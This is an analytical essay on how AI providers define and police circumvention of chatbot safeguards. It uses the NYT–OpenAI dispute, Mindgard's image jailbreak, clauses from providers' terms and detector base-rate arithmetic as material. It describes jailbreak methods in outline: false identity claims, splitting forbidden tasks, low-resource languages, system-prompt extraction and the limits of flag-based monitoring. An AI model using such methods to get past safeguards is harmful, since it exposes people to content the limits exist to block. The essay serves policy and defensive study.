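OWASP's definition of prompt injection doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. The earlier text includes unintentional injection and gives the example of an employer who puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction triggers it by asking a chatbot to improve a CV. An engineer has good reason to count this as an injection, because outside text has redirected the model and the weakness needs attention whoever caused it. But if a platform used the same definition as a rule of conduct, the applicant would break the rule by asking for help with a CV.

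Both organisations write for people who defend systems and want to know what an attacker could do, so their definitions refer to "attackers". A reviewer, however, has to establish whether the user is an attacker at all. Respan points out that OWASP's publications have no legal force, though auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. Some of this vocabulary will therefore probably end up in contracts, where it will serve a different purpose.

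Bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, tend to define success by the model's output. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI offered a reward for a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry set from a fresh conversation. This criterion works because participants have permission and have declared their purpose, so only the result is in doubt. But it is much stricter than a usage policy needs. A prompt that got just one of the ten answers would not earn the reward, but an ordinary user who wrote it could still have broken the terms.

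### Six requests

The tests are easier to tell apart in particular cases. Suppose a novelist asks for a gruesome murder scene, is refused, and tries again after explaining that it is for a crime novel. A nurse asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous and truthfully says that she works on a hospital ward. A stranger who has never worked in a hospital copies her message word for word because he wants to poison someone. Another user asks for several ordinary-looking pieces of code that together make a program for stealing passwords. A curious customer asks a shop's chatbot what instructions it has. Someone else asks in Zulu how to make fireworks at home and gets an answer that the filters would have blocked in English.

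In this hypothetical example, the provider allows gore in fiction, gives information about dangerous doses only to health workers, and gives nobody recipes for fireworks. The allowance for fiction is realistic, since OpenAI's guidance on ChatGPT's behaviour, quoted in a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, bans extreme gore except in artistic and other suitable contexts. In the table, "yes" means the request counts as circumvention under that test.

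| Request | Wording | Purpose | Output | Permission | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist rephrases after a refusal | Yes: fiction and rewording are on the list | No: wants a scene that the provider allows | No: the scene is allowed | No: fiction needs no special permission | Yes, if a refusal counts as notice |
| Nurse truthfully states her job | Yes: claims an identity | No: wants to keep patients safe | Yes: the safeguards normally withhold this answer | Unclear: health workers may ask, but nobody has checked that she is one | No: believes that she may ask |
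| Stranger types the same sentence | Yes: same words | Yes: lies to get past a refusal | Yes: same answer | Yes: he isn't a health worker | Yes: the lie suggests that he expected a refusal |
| User splits a forbidden task | No: each part looks ordinary | Yes: wants the forbidden whole | No for each answer, yes for the finished program | Yes: the provider allows the parts but not the whole | Yes, if he split the task to avoid a refusal |
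| Customer asks a shop's bot for its instructions | Yes: asks for hidden text | No: is curious | Yes, if the bot reveals text that the shop wanted to hide | Unclear: the shop hasn't said | No: nobody told him that the text was private |
| Zulu speaker doesn't know the filters are weaker | Yes, if less common languages are on the list | No: is asking in her own language | Yes: the provider withholds this from everyone | Yes: nobody has permission for this answer | No |

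Most people would probably say that only the stranger and the password thief broke the rules. The wording test does worst, because it flags everyone except the password thief. The purpose test gets all six right, but only because the descriptions state each person's purpose. A reviewer would have to infer it from the same messages that the wording test uses. The knowledge test is wrong only about the novelist, who knew about the refusal but was asking for something the provider allows.

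Security guidance partly supports the shop's customer. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control, since users can infer many of its restrictions by using the chatbot. SecureFlag, summarising the broader category that replaced this one in 2026, tells developers to assume that users can discover hidden instructions. NIST, however, classes prompt extraction as an attack and notes that a carefully written prompt can be a commercial secret. It also reports that a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of models and datasets. A shop that puts its largest permitted discount in the system prompt has ignored standard advice and has a weak complaint against someone who only asks to see the instructions.

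Extracting a system prompt can still be a step towards more serious misuse. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker obtains a system prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and running code, then writes an injection to override those instructions. A shop's reviewer would therefore learn more from what the customer did next than from the question.

### The nurse and the stranger

The nurse and the stranger sent identical text and received the same answer, so a test that considers only the text or only the output will treat them alike and misjudge one. A better classifier can't fix this, because the message doesn't contain the information that separates them. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as a verified occupation, other conversations on the account or the questions that followed. The same problem arises with the request in Zulu if an English speaker uses a translation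 program to write it because he has heard that the filters are weaker in that language.

A provider that must answer or refuse immediately often can't look for other evidence of intent, so it has to risk either helping someone who means harm or refusing someone honest. Let *p* be the share of people sending a given message who mean harm, *H* the expected harm from answering one of them, and *C* the harm from refusing one honest person. Blocking the message is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If two senders in every hundred mean harm, *H* has to be more than 49 times *C*. A question about dangerous painkiller doses may not meet that threshold, because someone who means harm can find the answer in a library and a nurse may need it quickly. A request for help with a biological weapon could exceed the threshold many times over.

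This calculation can justify refusing the nurse, but not deciding that she broke a rule. If two in a hundred senders broke the rule, a reviewer who found all hundred in breach would be wrong about 98 of them. Blocking a prompt and accusing its sender therefore need different standards, a distinction Anthropic's usage policy also makes.

A woman caring for her sick father might falsely say that she is a nurse because she expects the chatbot to tell her to call a doctor otherwise. She has lied to get past a restriction, so she has circumvented it if purpose means her immediate aim. Few people would treat her the same as a poisoner who tells the same lie. The simplest way to reflect this is to use the immediate aim to decide whether there was a breach, and the reason behind it to decide how serious the breach was. The real nurse, who told the truth and believed that she was allowed to ask, committed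 no breach.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how the tests work when the user is neither a criminal nor an ordinary customer. The newspaper sued for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its complaint included an exhibit of ChatGPT answers that closely reproduced its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. In its motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said it took tens of thousands of attempts to get these answers, and that the newspaper succeeded only by exploiting a bug with deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use.

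Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. The Times replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that the Times gave a fuller answer in a March 2024 filing. It argued that it could obtain memorised stories with just the opening words or sentences of its articles, and that OpenAI was treating the detection of its own copying as wrongdoing.

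The Times's and OpenAI's accounts of the prompting can both be true. If a prompt containing an article's opening lines worked once in 200 attempts, 20,000 attempts would produce about 100 articles. That would fit both the simple prompts the Times described and the large effort OpenAI described. Under a wording test, quoting the start of an article looks innocent, since students and researchers often do it. The number of attempts is better evidence that the newspaper was after something unusual, but persistence doesn't make a prompt deceptive.

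NIST's taxonomy partly supports both sides. Its examples of attacks that extract training data include work by researchers who gave a model a single sentence, let it continue, and recovered fragments of New York Times articles. This classification fits OpenAI's description of such prompting as an attack, but the example also supports the newspaper's point that an attacker may need only a quotation.

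The output test is hard to apply here because the forbidden text belonged to the user, the New York Times. Any reason OpenAI had to stop ChatGPT from reproducing the articles can't have been to keep them from the newspaper. It is also uncertain whether the newspaper got past a safeguard. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) reports that OpenAI attributed the answers partly to unintended "regurgitation", which it was working to fix. A model that repeats its training data when given an opening sentence may simply have a defect. Taking advantage of a defect may break another term, but it is circumvention only if a safeguard was in place to prevent it.

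OpenAI also argued that "in the ordinary course" nobody can use ChatGPT to serve up Times articles at will, in a passage quoted in Bend Bulletin's *OpenAI* (2024). This matters in a copyright case because it bears on whether ChatGPT replaces a subscription. It is much less relevant to whether the prompts broke the rules, since plenty of unusual uses are allowed.

The permission test favours OpenAI, which shows the test's main weakness. The Times suspected the company of copying its work and needed to see what the model would produce. If such testing required the provider's consent, the provider could stop critics from gathering evidence against it. Judged by its immediate aim, the Times may well have been trying to get ChatGPT to produce something OpenAI didn't want it to, but it did so to support a legal claim, and a fair rule would have to give that reason considerable weight.

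In April 2025 the judge, Sidney Stein, dismissed some of the newspaper's claims but let its main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that OpenAI had contributed to its users' infringement. At that stage a judge takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true, so the ruling did not settle whether the prompts were deceptive or broke the terms.

### A prompt that never asked for the forbidden images

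In the summer of 2026 the security company Mindgard reported a prompt that gave almost no sign of the images it would produce. The company had slightly altered a widely shared prompt for making funny pictures, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished in June. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called the prompt "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction". It specified no subject, but ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, responded with gory and sexualised images, including one of a frightened young woman tied up and gagged in a bare room.

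In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that the prompt also worked on Grok, which produced images of nude women and bloody body parts with little or no instruction. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard's explanation was that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. If circumvention is judged by output, Mindgard circumvented Grok's safeguards and Axios did not, although both sent the prompt to see whether it would work.

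Suppose a teenager copies a similar prompt from social media, hoping for a silly picture, and gets a mutilated body. Neither the wording nor her purpose gives any reason to blame her, but the output test would still put her in breach for a picture she didn't ask for and may find distressing. That result is plausible, since OpenAI's terms make users responsible for the chatbot's answers. The knowledge test avoids it, at least for the first picture. If she then sends the same prompt another twenty times to see more bodies, her purpose and knowledge have changed.

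Mindgard's researchers are in a different position because they were looking for failures. Their prompt was a jailbreak in NIST's sense if they meant to get past the image restrictions, even though they planned to report the result. Neither the BBC report nor the Axios report mentions permission from either provider. Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May but received only an automated reply. A strict permission test would put Mindgard in breach for finding a fault that the provider needed to repair.

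Grok's terms of service complicate the knowledge test. They warn that the service may respond with sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or "input suggestive or coarse language". A user who reads this might conclude that such pictures are a normal feature and that no safeguard blocks them. The warning also doesn't describe Mindgard's case, because its prompt never explicitly requested sexual or violent content. OpenAI's position was clearer, since its policies prohibit sexual violence and attempts to bypass its safeguards, but nobody can tell from those policies that a joke prompt will lead to either.

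### How broad the definition should be

The argument for a broad definition is that attackers adapt to a narrow one. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company added safeguards against Mindgard's prompt, but the researchers said that further small changes still produced disturbing images. Shen and colleagues had exposed the same weakness in 2023 by rewording jailbreaks. A rule that named particular techniques would have the same weakness as a filter that blocked particular prompts, and new techniques would also make it out of date. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 edition extended prompt injection to instructions hidden in images and audio files, which a rule about typed text would not cover.

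A broad definition also lets a provider act on failed attempts. Someone who spends a week trying to get help with a poison is a cause for concern even if every safeguard holds. A provider that could act only after a harmful answer would have to wait for a safeguard to fail.

A broad definition, however, can turn ordinary prompting into a breach. If it covers everyone in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had pushed back against a refusal, many users will have technically broken the rules, and the provider can choose which of them to pursue, including researchers and newspapers that embarrass it. Cautious users may also stop after a mistaken refusal and go without help they were entitled to.

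Attackers change their methods, which is a reason to leave the definition's list of methods open, but not to include people who weren't trying to get past a restriction. A rule could therefore cover every technique, known or unknown, but apply only when users try to obtain something that they know, or plainly should know, the provider restricts. Testers with permission would be exempt, and the prompt's wording and the chatbot's output would be evidence of what the user was trying to do.

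On the facts given earlier, the stranger and the password thief would be in breach of this rule. The novelist would not, because the provider allows gore in fiction and a mistaken refusal doesn't make her second attempt a breach. The woman who posed as a nurse to help her father would be in breach, though not a serious one. Mindgard would need the exception for testers, and the New York Times would need a similar exception or a provider willing to give weight to its reasons.

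Requiring proof of intent will let some guilty users go unpunished. A skilled attacker can write a prompt that works on the first try and claim to have been surprised by the answer, leaving the reviewer with little evidence of intent. Repeated rewording after clear refusals, a false claim to be the model's administrator, or an encoded request would each make the attacker's claim harder to believe, but a single fluent prompt may include none of these. The provider can still block the prompt and repair the safeguard without proving what the user intended.

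## Writing the clause

OpenAI bans circumvention in two differently worded documents, neither of which defines a safeguard. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users outside Europe, forbids them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Its *Usage policies* (2026), the list of forbidden uses that the contract makes binding, contains only the phrase "circumventing our safeguards".

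xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned circumvention in a single sentence. The company is now called SpaceXSI, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) keeps that sentence, slightly changed, and adds three more bans that cover much the same conduct. None of the four applies to people who use the company's chatbot, Grok, inside the social network X. X's own terms cover those users instead.

X's rule is the one that names prompt engineering. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, the terms that took effect on 15 January 2026 forbid jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. Users who relied on X's own summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), would hardly have noticed, because it mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". X revised its terms again in October, and its *Updates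 to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change to this ban.

Google and Microsoft each have one rule for AI and another for their services in general. Google's AI rule is its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). ConductAtlas, a monitoring service, reproduces Google's general rule in *Prohibited Conduct and Acceptable Use*, from a copy it archived in July 2026. Microsoft (2025) bans jailbreaking by name in its terms for the Copilot chatbot, and Microsoft's *Policies*, which covers the company's consumer services, also bans it by name.

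| Document | Date | Words of the ban | Does it mention intent? | Exception for permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy | As of November 2026 | "Intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails"; jailbreaking and prompt injection are examples | Yes | "prior authorization" |
| OpenAI, terms of use | 1 January 2026 | "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | No | None in the clause |
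| OpenAI, usage policies | 20 November 2026 | "circumventing our safeguards"; "unsolicited safety testing" | No | Case by case, for specific partners |
| SpaceXSI, acceptable use policy | 14 August 2026 | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection"; "Don't circumvent safeguards" | No | None for the first ban; "official written consent" for the second |
| xAI, acceptable use policy | 2 January 2025, since replaced | "Don't circumvent safeguards" | No | "official blessing" |
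| X, terms of service, as PiunikaWeb reported them | 15 January 2026 | "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" | Yes, an aim of overriding safety controls | None reported |
| Google, general terms, in ConductAtlas' copy | 5 May 2026 | "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" | No | Google's "safety and bug testing programs" |
| Google, AI policy | 17 December 2024 | "Circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters" | No | Discretionary, for example for science or art |
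| Microsoft, Copilot terms | 24 October 2025 | "prompt-based manipulation", "jailbreaking" | No | None in the clause |
| Microsoft, general policies | Undated | Attempting to "jailbreak" an AI system | Only through the word "attempting" | Limited, for content of value to news, research or art |

### Naming the technique or the result

Users can look up the techniques that a clause names, but the definitions they find may not help. NIST defines a jailbreak by the attacker's intention, while OWASP's older text defined it by its effect on the model. "Adversarial prompting" has an even looser meaning. Microsoft's "prompt-based manipulation" has no accepted meaning, and since every prompt is an attempt to steer the model, it could cover any prompt. The Microsoft terms define "Prompt", "Response" and "Creations", but they don't define either of the two things that users must not do with a prompt.

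X's wording is the riskiest because "prompt engineering" is the ordinary name for writing prompts that work well, such as asking for a reply in plain English and including an example of the style. The ban is reasonable if the qualifier that PiunikaWeb reports, about overriding safety controls, applies to all three techniques, but if a reader could apply it only to prompt injection, X has banned careful prompting.

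Google's AI policy comes closer to naming a result. Its example of circumvention is "manipulating the model to contravene our policies", and users can read those policies. But the policy bans generating or distributing content that "facilitates" circumvention, and that wording fits someone who uses Gemini to write a jailbreaking guide better than someone who types a jailbreak. The page on enforcement, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, is clearer because it states that the company looks for attempts to circumvent safety protections, such as prompt injections.

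A clause can also name the thing it protects. Since November 2026, OpenAI has forbidden users to "attempt to extract protected reasoning", including by circumventing safeguards. Even a user who has never heard of jailbreaking can see roughly what is forbidden. But a company needs a separate clause for each thing it wants to protect.

Anthropic combines the two approaches. Its general wording covers any restriction in its products, but it lists jailbreaking as an example of "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". The user who gets a page of swearing from a fictional parrot has bypassed a restriction without producing anything harmful, and could argue that the example shows what kind of bypass Anthropic meant. Anthropic could answer that an example doesn't limit a rule. Both readings are reasonable, and that ambiguity is a flaw in a rule that can lead to someone losing their account.

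The choice of verb can also determine whether a clause covers failed attempts. OpenAI's terms forbid users to "attempt to" reverse engineer its services, but the item on safety mitigations says only "bypass". A user whose jailbreak failed could fairly point out that OpenAI covered attempts in one item but not the other. Microsoft avoids this problem by covering both "attempting to" and "successfully" bypassing. However, its clause protects access to the services, which a jailbreaker usually has already.

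Most of these clauses protect only the provider's own limits. OpenAI's covers measures that "we put on our Services", and Anthropic's covers guardrails "established within our products". The visitor who got a sonnet out of the garden shop's assistant bypassed a limit that the shop had set, so the shop needs its own clause if it wants to prohibit this. A developer that offers a model for download might not run the chatbot at all, so Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires anyone who obtains the model not to use it, or "allow others to use" it, for the listed purposes.

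A ban on bypassing safeguards also doesn't obviously cover people who write jailbreaks for others, since they may never send the prompt themselves. SpaceXSI covers them by forbidding users to help another person break the policy. When Reddit closed a forum devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks in 2025, it cited a vaguer rule, Rule 8, which PiunikaWeb explains usually concerns interference with the normal use of Reddit. Some users guessed that the real reason was Reddit's data-sharing deals with AI companies, but they couldn't tell from the rule whether they were right.

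### Intent, examples and headings

Anthropic is the only chatbot provider in the table whose ban includes the word "intentionally". The word protects the job applicant who triggers a hidden instruction by asking for help with a CV. But it could mean either that the user intended to send the prompt or that they intended its effect. "With the aim of bypassing" would have made clear that the ban requires intent to cause the effect.

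A clause that omits "intentionally" doesn't necessarily cover accidents, because "bypass" and "circumvent" suggest some purpose in ordinary English. Nobody would say that a driver circumvented a roadblock she never saw. But a company that relies on this implication leaves users to argue the point after losing their accounts. Anthropic's policy also weakens this reading, because one item includes "intentionally" while another, which forbids behaviour that circumvents the guardrails "of other platforms or services", leaves it out. A reader who compares the two could conclude that the second applies even to accidents.

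Examples in a clause help the many users who don't know what a guardrail is. They can also narrow the rule, because courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. Microsoft's list of "technical attacks, excess usage, prompt-based manipulation" and jailbreaking ends with "other abuses", under the heading "Don't damage our ability to provide Copilot to you and others". Because of that heading, a user who coaxed Copilot into writing a rude limerick could argue that this didn't damage Microsoft's ability to provide Copilot to anyone, though the argument might fail because the list names jailbreaking.

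SpaceXSI lists jailbreaking under the heading "Comply with the law", as an example of "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities". This could lead a user to think that jailbreaking is a crime in itself, though a contract can't make it one.

### Permission in writing

SpaceXSI's "official written consent" improves on xAI's earlier "official blessing". Neither side could be sure whether a friendly reply from an employee on social media counted as a blessing. Written consent leaves a record and fits SpaceXSI's consumer terms, which exclude any statement by an employee from the agreement.

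The exception applies to only one of the four bans. A tester with signed consent may circumvent safeguards under the last ban but still falls under the earlier ban on jailbreaking. A sensible court would read the policy as a whole and honor the consent. But a company that asks strangers to attack its product shouldn't make them rely on that, especially when adding one phrase would fix the problem. Google's general terms ban the same three techniques in the same words and attach the exception to them.

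OpenAI has made its rule stricter. An older wording, which WiredWhite reproduces, let people circumvent safeguards if OpenAI supported the work or if it was related to certain research. The current policy has no general research exception and adds the ban on "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, that ban covers a mother who asks ChatGPT a few awkward questions before letting her son use it. It would also have covered the Axios reporters who tried Mindgard's prompt on Grok if they had tried it on ChatGPT. OpenAI presumably has neither case in mind.

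Google and Microsoft have a different kind of exception, for areas such as science, education and art. Google says it "may" make these exceptions, so nobody can count on one in advance. Microsoft's are for valuable content, so they may not help a researcher whose offence is jailbreaking itself and whose results interest only engineers.

### Restrictions that nobody can look up

A ban on "circumventing our safeguards" is flawed because users can't tell what the safeguards are for. Suppose the model refuses a request, the user rewords it, and the model answers. If the restriction is whatever the model refuses, the clause prohibits nothing here, since the model didn't refuse the second wording. The restriction could instead be whatever the provider wanted the model to refuse, in which case the user may well have broken it, but only the provider knows what that was.

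A published list of forbidden uses solves part of the problem, but it won't match the model's behaviour, because models and classifiers also block requests that the policies allow. Users can't work out one company's limits from another's either, because policies differ between developers. A user whose request is refused has to guess whether the refusal comes from the contract, a cautious classifier or a quirk of training.

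Users can't see some limits, such as those in a shop's hidden system prompt, until they hit them. The practical remedy is to show a notice when the chatbot refuses a request, as Fable 5 does, and preferably to name the rule in that notice.

The limits also change, as Fable 5's did each time Anthropic updated its classifiers. OpenAI promises users at least 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that materially harm them, but a new classifier isn't a change to the terms. If the contract forbids bypassing whatever safeguards are in place at the time, the provider can change what its users have promised without telling them.

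A ban on circumventing safeguards can fairly cover new safeguards without 30 days' notice when they block help with nerve agents, just as a ban on picking locks covers new locks. This reasoning is weaker when a refusal may be a mistake and the service's own help page suggests editing the message and trying again.

### The case for staying vague

Drafters have a serious reason to avoid precision, because a precise clause shows attackers what it leaves out. This is a good argument against listing techniques, but not against listing results. Anthropic's published rules already bar users from modifying biological agents to make them more transmissible or more resistant to medical countermeasures, and reading that rule doesn't bring anyone closer to a weapon. The clause itself doesn't block attacks, so someone who finds a gap in the wording still has to get past the classifiers.

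An attacker who finds a gap in the wording may still lose the account. OpenAI can suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm", whether or not they broke a rule. A provider with that power can write a circumvention clause that ordinary people understand, even if it doesn't cover everything, and use the suspension power for cases it didn't foresee.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for fine detail. A list of exactly which pathogen questions the classifier allows would help an attacker prepare requests that would pass, so a provider has reason to publish the category but not the threshold. People working close to the threshold then can't know where it lies, so the provider should treat a first refusal as notice of the limit, not as an accusation.

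### How courts treat unclear terms

When a contract term has two plausible meanings, courts in many legal systems choose the one less favourable to the party that wrote it. Lawyers call this *contra proferentem*, reading against the drafter. California law governs OpenAI's terms of use, and the state's Civil Code applies the rule when other rules of interpretation leave the uncertainty unresolved. Chatbot users don't negotiate the terms, so there is rarely any doubt about who caused the uncertainty.

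European consumers have firmer protection. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 requires written terms to be in plain, intelligible language and gives ambiguous terms the meaning most favourable to the consumer. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has an equivalent rule. Under either rule, Microsoft's ban on "prompt-based manipulation" would probably cover deceptive attacks but not ordinary steering.

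This helps only where a term is unclear. A ban on "any attempt to obtain an answer that the model has refused" would be clear but far too wide, and a court couldn't fix that by choosing the meaning that is best for the consumer. The user would have to argue that the term is unfair, which in both systems means that, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer.

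The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that give a business the exclusive right to interpret the contract. A ban on getting around any of the model's refusals is close to such a term, because the provider decides what counts as a breach each time it retrains the model. The provider would reply that the ban protects other people from serious harm and that the consumer is free to leave. The clause covers requests about explosives as well as requests for a swearing parrot, and the provider's reply is much stronger for the explosives.

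Drafting the clause too broadly is therefore risky. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may not rewrite an unfair term to make it acceptable and must leave it out. A provider that bans too much could find that its clause no longer binds even a consumer who really was seeking information on explosives. Companies that want an enforceable ban on dangerous circumvention have good reason to keep it separate from a ban on rephrasing.

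Some providers already adjust their terms for Europe, and OpenAI has separate terms for it. SpaceXSI reserves the right to cut off users outside Europe for any reason, or for none where the law allows, but its terms require "a reasonable and valid basis" for cutting off Europeans. These consumer rules mostly don't help business customers, who get the weaker protection of general contract law.

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act adds duties that don't depend on a dispute with a particular user. A company within its scope must explain in its terms any restrictions on the information that users provide, and the tools and procedures, including automated ones, that it uses to moderate content. The language must be clear, plain and unambiguous. The company must also tell users about significant changes to the terms and apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately,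 with regard to users' fundamental rights.

The Act regulates intermediaries, meaning services that carry or store other people's information. It therefore applies much more easily to X than to a stand-alone chatbot that writes its own answers. X's undefined ban on "prompt engineering" is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement for unambiguous language, and a notice about "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" gives users little information about the ban.

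### Redrafting one sentence

Take a provider whose rule reads:

> You may not circumvent our safeguards.

It is short and covers every technique, but it has all the defects described above. The first change is to replace the safeguards with a list that users can read:

> You may not use our service to obtain anything on our list of restricted content.

This removes the circularity. The user with the parrot is no longer in breach unless the provider puts swearing on the list, which it may be too embarrassed to do. That is a real loss of control, though perhaps a healthy one. The new sentence also has two faults of its own. It puts the teenager in breach when a joke prompt produces a mutilated body, and it lets off the man who spends a week failing to get help with a poison. Both faults come from looking only at the output, so the next version looks at what the user was trying to do:

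> You may not try to obtain anything on our list of restricted content if you know that we restrict it, or if that would be obvious to an ordinary user.

This wording excludes the teenager but covers the unsuccessful attacker. Its drawback is that the reviewer needs evidence of what the user knew. The reference to an "ordinary user" is meant to stop the provider from arguing that everyone knows any rule it has published, however hard it is to find.

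A user might still think that a clever method is a way round the rule, so the clause needs a sentence on methods:

> This applies whatever method you use, including false claims about who you are, encoded text and requests split into parts.

The examples give fair warning to the stranger who poses as a nurse and to the user who assembles a password stealer from innocent-looking pieces. They will date. "Whatever method you use" keeps the list open when they do, but it may also worry people who use the same methods honestly. They need a sentence too:

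> Rewording a request, explaining your reasons truthfully, writing fiction or using another language is not a breach in itself.

This wording could reassure most of the people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had pushed back against a refusal. Attackers will also quote it to reviewers, who can point to its last two words and reply that rewording can still be evidence of what someone was trying to get. Reviewers can no longer decide a case just by spotting a technique.

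Then comes permission:

> You may test our safeguards if we have agreed in writing, or within a testing programme that we have published.

The sentence gives testers something they can show to a reviewer, and the provider knows who they are. But it doesn't cover Mindgard or the New York Times. An exception for good-faith testing without consent could cover both, but any attacker could then claim to be testing in good faith.

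The last addition deals with change:

> We date every change to the list, and a refusal or block does not add to it.

Under this clause, retraining a classifier doesn't change the contract. The provider can block a new danger within the hour, but it can't treat users as having broken the rule until it has updated the list. A provider that can't accept this limit can use its power to suspend accounts for risk, and should then tell the user that risk is the reason for the suspension.

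The clause has grown from six words to just over a hundred, so fewer people will read it and lawyers will have more wording to dispute. The provider also still has to write the list, and entries such as "inappropriate content" would only move the vagueness from the clause to the list.

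## Detecting and blocking manipulation

A provider can enforce a rule against circumvention only when it detects a violation. A popular chatbot handles far more conversations than people could read, so providers rely mostly on software to detect violations and pass a small share of conversations to human reviewers.

### From a live score to a human reviewer

Scoring the prompt is the only step that can stop a request before the model has written anything, but the classifier has little information at that point. A question about the solvents in paint remover looks the same whether the user wants to strip a door or cause harm, and the user hasn't yet sent the next message, which might make the intent clear.

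A classifier that checks the chatbot's answer evaluates what the user is about to receive, so it can catch swearing even when the prompt was polite. But it has to decide within moments, often from a partial answer, and wrongly blocking an answer interrupts the user's work.

A provider that reviews stored conversations can see how each one ended and can search old records for jailbreaks it has only recently learned about. However, this review happens too late to stop users from receiving the answers.

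Linking conversations by account lets a platform see the parts of a password stealer together when someone asks for each one in a new chat. It also shows persistence, such as forty rewordings of one question in an evening.

An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. Anthropic forbids users to coordinate malicious activity across several accounts or to create extra ones to avoid detection. To enforce this rule, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together, perhaps from a shared payment card or nearly identical prompts. Such clues also connect innocent people, since colleagues may share a company card and strangers may paste the same prompt from a forum.

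Human reviewers can judge whether a user's explanation is plausible, or notice that the "victim" in a chat is a character in a novel. Anthropic's safeguards team includes threat intelligence specialists as well as people who work on policy, enforcement and data science. Someone who follows a particular criminal group may recognise a name that a classifier would miss. But reviewers are slow, and users have good reason to dislike strangers reading their chats. Reviewers also mostly see only what the software flags, so they will probably learn of an unflagged attack only if a victim or another outsider reports it.

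### Why most flags can be wrong

When manipulation is rare, a detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false flags. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations and 1 in 1,000 involves manipulation. Its detector catches 95% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 9,500 manipulative conversations and 99,900 others, so only about 9% of its 109,400 flags are correct.

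This is the base-rate problem: when the thing sought is rare, even a small error rate on everything else produces more false flags than true ones. Let *p* be the share of conversations that involve manipulation, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of flags that are right is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When manipulation is this rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If the provider cuts that rate from 1% to 0.1%, false flags fall to 9,990 and about 49% of flags are correct. If the rate stays at 1% but the detector improves to catch every manipulative conversation, the share of correct flags rises only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

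The formula also gives reason to be cautious about accuracy figures from tests. If a company tests the same detector on a collection in which half the conversations are attacks, 99% of the detector's flags will be right. That share is so high because attacks are 500 times as common in the collection as in the provider's real traffic. Creo and colleagues' figure of about 5% came from public collections that attract jailbreakers, so a provider would be unwise to use it in the formula.

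False flags also use up reviewers' time. At five minutes each, 109,400 flags would take more than 9,000 hours, about a year's work for five people. At the lower false-positive rate, they would take about 1,600 hours. A provider that can't pay for even 1,600 hours of review may leave decisions to software that it would rather have people make.

### Waiting for a second flag

A provider can reduce mistaken cases by waiting until an account has more than one flag. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 1% of honest conversations and miss 5% of manipulative ones, with each mistake independent of the others. If 10 million accounts have two conversations each, and 1 account in 1,000 manipulates the chatbot both times, the detector would flag both conversations for 9,025 of the 10,000 manipulators and for 999 honest accounts. About 90% of the accounts with two flags would therefore belong to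 manipulators, but the provider would miss nearly 10% of manipulators, compared with 5% when it judges a single conversation.

The method works less well if the provider just adds up flags over time. An honest user with 200 conversations in a year has about a 60% chance of getting at least two false flags. The provider has to compare the number of flags with the amount of use, or count only flags that come close together.

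Relying on repeated flags works badly for people whose honest work keeps triggering the detector. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, asks about exploits all day. If the detector wrongly flags 40% of her conversations, she has about a 95% chance of at least two flags in ten conversations, while an ordinary honest user has a 0.4% chance. Her flags all result from her job, so the provider learns hardly anything from the tenth that it didn't learn from the first. A toxicologist or a crime novelist could have the same problem.

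Anthropic warns that even allowed security work may run into refusals and classifier blocks. Its access programme for security users has three tiers. Two are only for organisations, one with up to 75 approved users and the other with up to 25. Membership helps a reviewer interpret a security tester's flags by comparing them with other testers' flags, since they would look alarming beside a typical customer's. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent, but membership doesn't prove that a user is honest, and a verified user who intends extortion can conceal it.

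### Recording a block

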